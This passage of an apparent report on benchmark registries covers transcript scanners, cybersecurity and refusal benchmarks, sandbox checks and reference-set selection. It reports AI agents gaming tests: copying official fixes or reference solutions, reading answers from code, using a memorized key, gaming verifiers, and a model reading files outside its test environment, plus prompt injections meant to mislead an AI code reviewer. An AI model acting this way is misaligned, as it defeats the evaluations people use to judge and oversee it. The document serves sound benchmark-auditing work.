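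GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller GPT-5-mini produced most of the transcripts, and GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also served as the scanners. Five people made 770 assessments during scanner development and 742 on a separate test set, and they discussed ambiguous cases. Because faults were rare, the researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for each type of fault. They then weighted the results to represent the whole test set.

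Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a scanner flags. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is high only if both are high. The last two columns count a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it.

| Fault | Faults found by people | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 F1 | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 F1 | Either, sensitivity | Either, F1 |
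|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Answer format ambiguity | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Guessing vulnerability | 19 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

GPT-5.4 was good at finding guessable tasks, but no scanner was reliable across all four faults. GPT-5.4 found about three-quarters of the tool failures, but only 16% of its flags for them were correct. Using both models helped most with answer formats, where they tended to catch different faults.

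These figures are rough. The sensitivity of 0.74 for tool failures is based on ten faults, and its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The people who graded the test set could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, and they may have missed some faults themselves. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners, so better ones are probably possible.

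Many false alarms came from a lack of context. GPT-5.4 often flagged missing software in CORE-Bench as a tool failure, although installing it is part of the test. In Tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and GPT-5.4 flagged ordinary conversation as leaked answers.

### Faults in three benchmarks

CORE-Bench had the widest range of confirmed faults. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final graph. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the code that draws the graph and answered without running the programs. Other tasks left out format requirements, so an agent could fail for answering "light blue" instead of "blue" or for giving the wrong number of decimal places. Some answers were easy to guess. Models sometimes reported a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, as "<0.05" because that value is common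 in scientific papers.

In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, some agents could read later changes to the project. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the programmers' comments. In several other tasks, the bug report already contained the solution. Some hidden tests rejected reasonable fixes for lacking details that an agent could not have inferred, such as the name of a folder.

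The evidence on KernelBench is weaker. Its prompt includes one instruction to give only the final program and another to give code that compiles and works in full. These instructions appear to conflict, which may have caused some failures. The reviewers rated this as a potential fault rather than a clear one.

### How many transcripts to read

A maintainer who reads 20 transcripts and finds nothing wrong has learned fairly little. The number of transcripts needed depends on how common a fault the maintainer wants to rule out and how often the reviewer would notice it.

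Suppose a fault appears in a share p of transcripts, and the reviewer has sensitivity s. The chance that a random transcript contains a fault and the reviewer notices it is ps. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n of them is (1 − ps)ⁿ. To rule out a fault rate of 5% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.05:

(1 − 0.05s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05s). The same method works for other fault rates:

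| Reviewer's sensitivity | Transcripts to rule out a 5% rate | Transcripts to rule out a 2.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59 | 119 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 239 |
| 0.25 | 239 | 478 |

Mohl and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 0.8 for people and 0.5 for scanners, and round the results up to about 75 and 120 transcripts. (For a 2.5% rate, they give 99 transcripts at perfect sensitivity and 199 at 0.5, but those numbers fit a rate of 3%.) The sensitivity they assume for scanners was too high in some cases. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to answer format faults was 0.25, so ruling out a 5% rate with it would take 239 clean transcripts.

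Inspect Evals used to require evaluation reports to include an analysis of transcripts from each model, which contributors could limit to 100 random samples. If a person who catches 80% of faults found none in 100 transcripts, that would rule out fault rates above about 3.7%. For a scanner that catches 50%, the limit would be about 5.9%.

The calculation assumes that someone confirms every flag, so that false alarms do not count as faults. It also assumes that the transcripts are independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same task. For a benchmark with only 50 tasks, reading at least one transcript from each task makes more sense. If three tasks had visible faults, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.8 would miss all three less than 1% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss them about 12% of the time.

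Mohl and colleagues recommend about 200 transcripts to estimate a fault rate to within 5 percentage points when the true rate is below 10%. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed faults, which could mean reading 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a fault. Mohl and colleagues had fewer than 100 confirmed faults for each of their four scanners.

Clean transcripts also show only what the tested models did. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave some models the correct solutions, but the models often ignored them and tried to do the tasks themselves, sometimes failing. A model more prone to cheating might have used the solutions to pass. The researchers therefore suggest adding agents that deliberately try to cheat, which would test a benchmark's defences better than more runs by models that don't.

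### What to automate and what to leave to people

A registry can already automate many checks that have clear answers. It can run the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. If the verifier uses a language model, the registry can submit the same answer several times and check whether the verdict changes. It can also test verifiers with damaged solutions. *Veritas* reports that a correct fix with one piece removed still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. For tasks that use live websites, the registry should repeat these checks on a schedule.

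AI tools, such as the automated audit from Wang and colleagues, can then search for less obvious faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a similar tool that found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them. Mohl and colleagues report that adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that one model found in ScienceAgentBench from 83.3% to 91.7%. Transcript scanners can flag more possible faults, but their error rates are too high for a registry to reject or approve a benchmark based on their results alone.

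People have to decide whether the suspicious behaviour is a fault, which depends on what the benchmark is for. Reading a label in the code is a sensible way to find out what a graph shows, but it defeats a test of whether an agent can reproduce a study. Programmers do sometimes receive bug reports that contain the solution, but such a report makes the task trivial. The reviewers in Mohl and colleagues' study reasonably disagreed about some cases. Registries could make these decisions easier by asking each submitter to state which ability the benchmark tests, what information the agent may use and which obstacles are intentional. This statement would also give scanners the context they often lacked.

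A person also has to decide what to do about a confirmed fault. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% limit in the sample-size calculation is arbitrary. A few ambiguous answer formats might justify a warning on the listing, while a single flaw that lets an agent pass every task is a good reason to withdraw any recommendation until someone fixes it. Because reviewers have limited time, they should start with flags that could change a pass or fail, then read some unflagged transcripts to see what the scanners are missing.

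## Handling cybersecurity and misuse benchmarks

In cybersecurity benchmarks, models attempt tasks that would be illegal outside a test, such as breaking into a server. Misuse benchmarks check whether models refuse harmful requests. A registry has to decide which of these benchmarks are worth listing and, separately, how to keep their code from harming the people who run it.

### What the listed tests can show

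UK AISI's catalogue has 14 listings under cybersecurity and 21 under safeguards. The safeguards category is loose. Most of its tests cover harmful requests, manipulation or attacks on AI agents, but two measure concern for animal welfare.

| Type of test | Examples | What the model has to do | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | SecQA, CyberMetric | Answer questions about security | Whether it can apply the knowledge |
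| Capture the flag | Cybench | Break into a prepared system and find a hidden text | Whether it could attack a real, defended network |
| Real vulnerabilities | CVE-Bench, CyberGym | Exploit or trigger a known flaw in real software | Whether it could find an unknown flaw |
| Refusal | AgentHarm, StrongREJECT | Decline harmful requests | Whether it also declines harmless ones |

Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to run and easiest to mark. GPT-4 wrote SecQA's questions from a security textbook and people vetted them, according to Inspect Evals. CyberMetric comes in sets of 80 to 10,000 questions. A low score on either is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks textbook knowledge is unlikely to be a capable attacker, while many people who have that knowledge could not break into a computer system.

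Cybench has 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, in fields such as cryptography and web security. Inspect Evals includes 39 of them. The maintainers removed the other because of its software licence, not because it was dangerous.

CVE-Bench uses 40 web application flaws from the CVE list, a public record of known vulnerabilities. CyberGym uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In CyberGym, the agent usually receives a description of the flaw and the program's code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. UK AISI's catalogue lists 6,028 samples for CyberGym because it counts each flaw four times, once for each level of help the agent can receive.

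In both benchmarks, the agent knows there is a flaw to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiled results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in June, found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code. *CyberGym-E2E* extends the original idea to discovery and repair, with 615 flaws. Only one test in Epoch AI's compilation focused on defence. In that test, CTI-REALM, models write rules for detecting attacks, and Inspect Evals does list it.

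AgentHarm gives agents 176 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. StrongREJECT measures how easily jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, produce harmful answers. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on both. A registry should therefore also recommend a benchmark such as XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer.

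### Current scores

Cybench is saturated. AI World shows scores rising from about 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to nearly 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had up to 30 attempts at each challenge. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, then solved every challenge it was given on the first attempt. *Section 3*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits. Anthropic had already concluded, after testing Opus 4.6, that Cybench no longer helped it track progress.

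CyberGym seems to have more room left. When the paper introducing it, *CyberGym*, came out, the best systems solved about 20% of its tasks. By June 2026 the leading scores were 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security specialists, and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Neowin. But Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the flaws are described too vaguely to work from, which would cap scores near 95%, and it suspects the real cap is lower.

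The likely reason is a mismatch between CyberGym's instructions and its verifier. An agent's input counts only if it crashes the flawed program and does not crash the repaired one. The prompt does not make clear that the agent must use the flaw described, so an agent that finds a different flaw, one the repair did not fix, can score zero for impressive work. Anthropic reports that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts. Epoch AI therefore treats the benchmark as essentially saturated.

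Readers need to know the settings to interpret a CVE-Bench score. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 tasks and gives the agent neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. The default settings in Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* run a single task and include a hint about the flaw, so the results are not comparable with OpenAI's. The listing gives no reference scores.

Fewer public results are available for the other types. Epoch AI's compilation includes neither SecQA nor CyberMetric. For refusals, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies mostly on the company's own tests, so it offers no leading score on AgentHarm or StrongREJECT. Shi and colleagues found StrongREJECT to be one of the easier benchmarks they ran, but results on other benchmarks did not predict well how it ranked systems. An easy refusal test can therefore add information that a harder coding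 test would not.

The companies now mostly use newer tests. Anthropic's September system card lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its cybersecurity evaluations, but not Cybench or CyberGym. ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, may already be saturated too, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of these flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires, so the model has solved about two-thirds of those that do. Neither benchmark appears in the cybersecurity category of UK AISI's catalogue.

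This delay can mislead users. In spring 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Some were judging an early version of the model, but Epoch AI also blames nearly saturated benchmarks. After adding newer tests, Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

A listing should also record whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards that block some cybersecurity work. A low score for Fable 5.1 on a hacking test could reflect its safeguards rather than the model's ability. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cybersecurity scores without the safeguards that customers encounter. Those scores help estimate what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer could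 get it to do.

### Remembered flaws and unclear goals

A model's training data may include details of public vulnerabilities. Mohl and colleagues included 80 CVE-Bench transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 in their study of AI scanners. In one, the model passed by using a secret key that appeared in neither the prompt nor any tool's output, and that it had apparently memorized from public material. Both scanners detected the key, but they and the human reviewer rated the case as inconclusive because it was unclear whether using the key was cheating. Other transcripts seemed to contain memorized exploits.

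Whether it matters that a model remembers an exploit from training depends on what the score is for. Real attackers also use public knowledge, so a remembered exploit is relevant to the danger to systems that nobody has updated. It is misleading as evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar flaw. CVE-Bench has a "zero-day" setting, named after flaws that defenders do not yet know about, in which the prompt gives no hint about the flaw, but the model may still remember a description of it from training.

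The benchmark's developers have since reduced the problem. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes a version that generates new secrets each time the test starts, so a model can no longer pass by recalling a key, though it may still recall the method of attack. Using newer vulnerabilities is a stronger defence against recall. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on a version built from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Some of that gap may come from familiarity with the older vulnerabilities, but the newer ones may simply be harder.

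Another weakness of CVE-Bench is its broad success conditions. An agent passes a task if it achieves any one of eight kinds of attack, and one instruction is to "modify the data in the database as much as possible". The reviewers and both scanners in Mohl and colleagues' study flagged such goals as potentially ambiguous. In another task, the agent obtained the right information but first submitted it in the wrong form because the instructions could be read in two ways. Every success also earns one point, so a minor intrusion scores the same as a serious one.

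Loose verifiers caused larger errors in the original CVE-Bench. Its developers became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a complex task. The agent had triggered the success signal without attacking the application. Fixing this fault in three tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. In nine other tasks, the verifier had accepted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had succeeded. The developers now require the agent to extract specific data, which cut success rates by up to 32.5%. Two tasks had also counted a failed login as a success.

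A registry's copy may lack such repairs. Inspect Evals based its implementation on an earlier version of the original code and notes that the original has changed since, but does not specify which corrections its copy lacks. A registry's maintainers can also introduce faults. In April 2026, Inspect Evals' maintainers fixed a bug that had made the CyberGym verifier test the wrong submission, and Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* warns that all earlier results are invalid. After the fix, GPT-4.1 solved 11.6% of the tasks, compared with 9.4% in the original paper. The 2.2-point difference would pass the old 5% rule, although it is nearly a quarter of the original score.

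A small sample of CyberGym takes up less space than the full 236 GB dataset, but it may rank systems less reliably because the tasks vary a great deal. Shi and colleagues found that three representative tasks reproduced a benchmark's ranking of systems with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with only 0.75 for CyberGym.

Automated review is also harder for this group. Mohl and colleagues' scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to answers, probably because the benchmark deliberately requires agents to obtain off-limits information. A general rule against reading hidden files makes no sense here, since the agent is supposed to break into the web application and cheats only if it reaches the scoring system directly. For a security benchmark, the submitter's statement of what the agent may use should therefore name the machines, files and accounts open to attack.

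### Open and private tasks

Open tasks let outsiders find faults like these. Epoch AI could examine CyberGym's descriptions, and Mohl and colleagues could read CVE-Bench's instructions alongside the transcripts. But open tasks are more exposed to contamination. A model may appear more dangerous than it is if it has seen the solution to a hacking task, or safer than it is if it has learned to refuse StrongREJECT's exact prompts. The second mistake is usually worse when someone is deciding whether to release the model.

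Open hacking benchmarks also carry some risk of misuse, because someone could use their tasks, practice environments and verifiers to train a model to attack systems. Abbas and colleagues accept that evaluation tools are inherently dual-use (usable for good or harm). They try to limit the danger by focusing on tests relevant to safety and working with safety organisations, but neither measure controls who downloads the code. Listing CVE-Bench or CyberGym probably adds only modest risk, because their code and the software flaws they draw on were already public. A collection of undisclosed flaws would add more risk, and a public registry should not host one.

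Private tasks reduce both risks, but outsiders then have to trust the owner. When Epoch AI compiled its results, for example, it had to read some of UK AISI's scores off published graphs. It also asked the security company Irregular to confirm that different AI developers' figures on Irregular's test were comparable. For the internal benchmark of another company, XBOW, Epoch AI could not confirm any details beyond a published chart of results.

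Private tests can provide evidence that saturated public ones cannot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. A perfect score on ExploitBench does not reveal that limit. But nobody outside Irregular can check whether its hardest tasks were solvable or its verifiers sound.

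Registries find it difficult to report on private test sets because there is no standard way to use them without risking contamination. Abbas and colleagues explain that researchers restrict access in different ways, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to obtain results. Even a careful evaluator may expose the tasks, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the prompts to that company.

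The proposal is for a centralised, trusted protocol for keeping private test sets and giving people access to them. It does not specify who would hold the tasks, which models could take the test or what the published results would include. In one workable version, a trusted host would run every model under the same conditions and publish the scores, error margins and harness, but not the tasks. Independent reviewers could inspect a sample of the tasks and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. AI companies would also have to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them.

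Without such a protocol, a registry can still list a private benchmark as long as the listing makes clear what outsiders cannot check. The registry should name the organisation that owns the tasks and the one that ran the models, and give the date of any outside review. Owners could also release old tasks after replacing them, so that others can at least judge the quality of past versions.

### The Register's security check

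Users of the Inspect Evals Register run a benchmark author's code on their own computers. That code normally runs the model's commands in a sandbox, such as a container. The sandbox protects the user from the model but not from harmful code written by the benchmark's author.

The Register's security check partly covers both dangers. According to Inspect Evals, Claude reads the submitted code and blocks any entry that mines cryptocurrency, sends the user's passwords or keys elsewhere, or runs arbitrary system commands. It also blocks any benchmark that runs model-written code with Inspect's "local" setting, which executes the code directly on the user's computer.

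The sales task shows why this rule applies to harmless benchmarks too. If the model's script deletes the wrong folder in a container, it ruins one trial, but on the user's computer it could accidentally delete real files or expose saved passwords. Containers can also fail. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had read files outside its test environment, and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

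A maintainer can override a security block by posting a command in a comment. This command differs from the one that waives Claude's other blocks, which makes it harder to waive a security finding by accident. Some override is necessary because an AI reviewer may mistake a legitimate hacking exercise for an attack on the user. But the guide does not require a written reason or a second maintainer's approval, and both would be sensible for this check.

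The check has other gaps. A malicious author could hide instructions in the code to mislead the AI reviewer. CodeIPI, one of the benchmarks in Inspect Evals, is meant to measure this kind of attack. The guide doesn't mention any review of the outside software packages that a benchmark installs. The check also doesn't cover the older collection, which includes Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

Internet access is a further risk, which the guide's list of blocked behaviour omits. A container with an open connection protects the user's files, but an agent inside it could still attack somebody else's website or look up published solutions to the task. Cybench's Docker option gives the agent unrestricted network access and a version of Linux with hacking tools, so Inspect Evals requires users to acknowledge the risks in a setting before running this option. The alternative, Kubernetes, can restrict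 which sites the agent may visit. The listing calls Docker the default in one place and Kubernetes the default in another, but the technical settings use Docker.

CyberGym's sandbox has no internet access. This is safer, but the agent cannot install extra software and must use the security tools provided. Blocking internet access is a good default for most security benchmarks, and authors who need a connection can name the sites the agent may reach. The listing should show these limits next to the score, since they affect both the user's risk and the difficulty of the test.

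## Choosing a reference set and retiring benchmarks from it

Most people who use a registry will run only a handful of its benchmarks, so they rely on the maintainers to recommend good ones. Maintainers can't simply pick the tests that models fail most often, because models fail at broken tasks as reliably as at difficult ones. Harbor-Index, the 82-task set from the Harbor team, is a well-documented attempt to separate difficult tasks from broken ones.

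### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks that they had ported to Harbor. For large benchmarks they had drawn a random sample, such as 249 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They then cut the pool in four steps:

| Step | Judge | Rule for keeping a task | Tasks left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty filter | Three leading models | They succeed in at most 6 of 18 attempts | 1,311 | 20% |
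| AI audit | Gemini 3 Flash | The tests match the instruction and the difficulty is genuine | 307 | 23% |
| Human review | 14 reviewers, then a panel of three | The same rule, then difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 | 33% |
| Repair | At least two senior reviewers per task | The task works and is still hard after repair | 82 | 82% |

The difficulty filter used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted every task three times with its own company's harness and three times with Terminus-2, a harness that works with any company's models.

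For the AI audit, Gemini 3 Flash received each task's instruction, tests and reference solution, and the transcripts of the 18 attempts. It had to read two to four transcripts and cite specific steps as evidence. It rejected a task if the verifier checked something that the instruction neither stated nor implied, as the sales task's verifier does when it rejects a dollar sign. It also rejected tasks that were hard only because of clerical details, such as an unstated number of decimal places.

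The human reviewers applied the same rule. One senior reviewer or two junior reviewers reviewed each task, and just over 110 tasks passed. A panel of three senior reviewers then chose 100 of them.

In the last step, reviewers and an AI judge looked for attempts that the verifier had wrongly passed or failed. The reviewers repaired the affected tasks, ran the models again and repeated the process until the set stopped changing. Terminal-Bench's launch post, *Harbor-Index*, describes one such repair to a task from FeatureBench, a test of adding features to software. The agent's container held the reference solution, and stronger models had been copying it.

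All four GAIA2 tasks that reviewers saw were in the broken third of the hardest candidates. GAIA2 tests AI assistants in a simulated environment, and in each of these tasks the verifier waited for simulated events that Harbor's adapter never triggered. One agent worked for 36 hours and received only empty notifications. The port had passed its parity experiment, but the score was 6% on both the original and the port, which is little evidence that the other 94% of tasks worked.

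The verifier for one SWE-bench Pro task checked for particular log messages and for hidden labels that testing software uses to find parts of a web page. The instruction didn't mention either, so a correct solution could fail.

### How far to trust the selection

Harbor-Index is designed to be hard for three particular models. If two of them solved a task every time, the filter would remove it for having 12 successes, but it would keep a task with six successes, all from one model. The filter therefore favours tasks that expose weaknesses shared by at least two of the three models, and a model with different weaknesses might score higher on the set than its general ability would suggest.

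Luck also affects which tasks pass the filter. If the attempts were independent, a task with a true solve rate of 40% would still pass about 37% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested nine models on the finished set, including six from developers that had no model in the filter. All six scored below 10%, so the set does not seem easy for models from other developers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both the filter and the final test, which may put it at a disadvantage against newer models such as GPT-5.5.

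The AI audit removed 1,004 tasks, far more than the people did. As a safeguard, Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit 74 of the same tasks. It agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on whether to accept 69 of them. Gemini 3 Flash rejected the other five, which Opus 4.7 accepted, so the team chose Gemini 3 Flash as the stricter and cheaper judge.

However, a strict audit can reject good tasks. Opus 4.7 accepted 21 of the 74 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash only 16, so the audit may have rejected about a quarter of the tasks that another judge would have kept. The human reviewers saw only the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash had passed, and they still found many of those broken. If they had also reviewed a random sample of its rejections, the team could have estimated how many good tasks it lost. Two language models can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that either is right.

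The panel's choices were partly a matter of taste. "Insight" has no agreed measure, and Shi and colleagues report no figure for how often the human reviewers agreed, because their methods changed during the work. The panel removed only about a tenth of the tasks it saw, so the earlier human review, which removed nearly 200, had more influence. If a third of the 307 candidates were broken, the reviewers must have removed about half of those 200 for other reasons.

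The finished set seems hard to cheat on. According to the launch post, an AI judge checked 1,414 attempts and found nine in which the agent had gamed the verifier. It attributed another 39 failures to faults in the verifier or the infrastructure. Terminal-Bench concludes that about 97% of the verdicts were right. That figure is flattering because nearly all the attempts were genuine failures. Only 134 were genuine passes, so 39 would be a large number by comparison if most of those failed attempts should have passed.

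### Scores on Harbor-Index

In Shi and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness scored highest, at 28.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code scored 20.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini CLI scored 13.4%. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM 5.2, scored 9.8%. A full run cost at most $293, so many teams can afford to test regularly.

Harbor-Index has only 82 tasks and one run per system, so it can't reliably rank models that are close together. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by six tasks, which could easily be chance. The results can still show that GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GLM 5.2.

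Two of the rules also keep scores low. Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no natural pass mark, so an agent must beat the best result the team had already seen and scores zero for matching it. At least 12 of the 82 tasks come from two benchmarks of this kind, GSO and AlgoTune. The time limits are also tight, typically 1.2 times what the fastest leading model needed. The six lower-scoring models ran out of time in 36.7% of their attempts, compared with 18.7% for the top three, so the score partly measures speed.

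The scores are already dated because they omit GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. The official leaderboard on Harbor Hub, where people download the tasks, had no entries in July 2026. Harbor Hub offers revision 1.4 of *harbor-index*, which has 80 tasks, alongside the original version with 82, so anyone who quotes a score needs to give the revision.

### Breadth or difficulty

Before building Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues tested 16 systems (eight models, each with two harnesses) on all 54 benchmarks. They used the results to ask how many benchmarks a reference set needs.

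Thirteen of the benchmarks were largely saturated, and many of the others gave similar information. One shared factor, which the researchers interpret as general capability, explained 67.1% of the variation in scores. A second factor explained 10.1% and separated the companies' own harnesses from Terminus-2. The researchers hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 6.3 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of 11.7 points.

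To find a smaller set, they compared how the benchmarks ranked the 16 systems. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two benchmarks rank the systems identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The selection went as follows:

1. Start with the benchmark that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, ignoring whether the correlation is positive or negative.
2. For each remaining benchmark, find its highest correlation with any benchmark already chosen.
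3. Add the one for which this figure is lowest, and repeat.

After 12 benchmarks were chosen, every remaining one had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. SWE-bench Verified was next in line, with a correlation of 0.70.

The 12 benchmarks include both hard and easy tests. Systems averaged 36% on CodePDE, which tests whether models can write programs to solve physics equations, and 92% on StrongREJECT. BigCodeBench is a hard programming test, but its scores could be predicted from other benchmarks to within about 3 points. Breadth is therefore a better guide than difficulty for maintainers adding to a reference set.

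One reason not to use Harbor-Index as a registry's whole reference set is that its difficulty filter removes tasks that models usually pass, which would include most of StrongREJECT. Harbor-Index is useful for tracking what the best agents still cannot do, but a registry also needs to check whether models continue to do easy but important things, such as refusing harmful requests.

The list of 12 isn't a ready-made reference set either. Random error lowers correlations, so the method tends to select noisy benchmarks. The first choice, CodePDE, has only five tasks, and two others, SLDBench and CyberGym, contributed eight and ten. A fault can also make a benchmark seem to measure a distinct ability. On ResearchCodeBench, which asks models to implement ideas from research papers, GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with Codex and 0.6% with Terminus-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.3% with Gemini CLI and zero with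 Terminus-2. These gaps suggest that the benchmark and Terminus-2 don't work together properly.

The cut-off of 0.7 is lenient as well. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation would disagree about which of two systems is better roughly a quarter of the time. Which benchmarks are hard to predict also depends on the measure. StrongREJECT is among the 12 because other tests predict its ranking of systems poorly, but its scores are among the easiest to predict in percentage points, since nearly every system scores about 90%. A low correlation is a good reason to examine a benchmark closely, but not enough to recommend it.

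### An index that keeps its old tests

Epoch AI handles old benchmarks differently in its Capabilities Index, which places models from 2023 onwards on a single scale. By September 2026 it combined 59 benchmarks and gave scores for 264 models. The benchmarks range from HellaSwag, an old test of choosing how a sentence continues, to recent ones such as FrontierCode. (The total counts the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately.)

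Instead of deciding which tests are hard enough to keep, Epoch AI estimates their difficulty from the scores. A standard formula for this kind of estimate is

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The following example uses invented numbers, with a set to 0.1:

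| Model's capability | Easy test (difficulty 120) | Hard test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 2% |
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 135 | 82% | 18% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The hard test barely separates the two weakest models, and the easy test barely separates the two strongest. The middle model has an informative score on both, which shows how much harder one test is than the other. The older, easy test stays useful because it fixes the lower part of the scale. Without it, Epoch AI could still see which models lead today but would know less about how much models have improved since 2023.

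Epoch AI first rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch AI also rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Otherwise, faulty questions would count as very difficult ones in the formula.

The index is better for tracking long-term trends than for choosing between recent models. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 (range 152.3 to 163.1) and Opus 4.7 scores 156.3 (range 153.5 to 163.9), so the ranges overlap almost completely. A single number also doesn't show what a model is good or bad at, so a registry that publishes an index still needs separate recommendations for each important ability.

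### Correcting FrontierMath

An easy benchmark can stay in an index, but its maintainers have to address faulty tasks. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath at 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest group. It now uses a second version and rescales the old results of models that have scores only on the first.

If 43% of the problems are faulty, a perfect model can score only 57%. Dividing a raw score of 40% by that maximum gives about 70%. If a model has scores on both versions of the benchmark, only its score on the newer version enters the index.

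Rescaling assumes that models score zero on the faulty problems and that the faults affect all models equally, so it cannot show whether one model lost more points than another. It also enlarges random error by the same factor as the score, so a margin of error of 3 points becomes 5.3. Rescaling is a reasonable way to keep results for models that nobody will test again, but running a model on corrected problems is better.

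### Replacing Terminal-Bench

The developers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, have repeatedly replaced it. The first version came out in May 2025. Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced version 2.0 to keep up with better models and to fix unreliable tasks. One task, which involved downloading a YouTube video, could become impossible overnight when YouTube changed its defences against bots. Three more versions followed in 2026:

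| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks and more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks |
| 4.0 | Later in 2026 | 66 | New resource limits, repairs and removal of saturated tasks |

Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 after an audit. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by the data company Snorkel AI, the audit found three kinds of fault: changes in outside services or software, time and memory limits too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests.

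*Benchmarks as Software*, a paper on the audit, compares 19 agents on the two versions. It reports that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the repairs, while the ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958. Version 2.0 was thus a fairly good guide to which agent was better, even though almost a third of its tasks had faults. It was a worse guide to how much work an agent could do, so corrections matter more to people who use a score to judge whether an agent can do a job than to people who only compare agents.

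The repairs kept the benchmark useful only briefly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on version 2.1, and every task had been solved by at least one system. Saturation was the stated reason for releasing Terminal-Bench 3.0, on which the best model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 34.4%.

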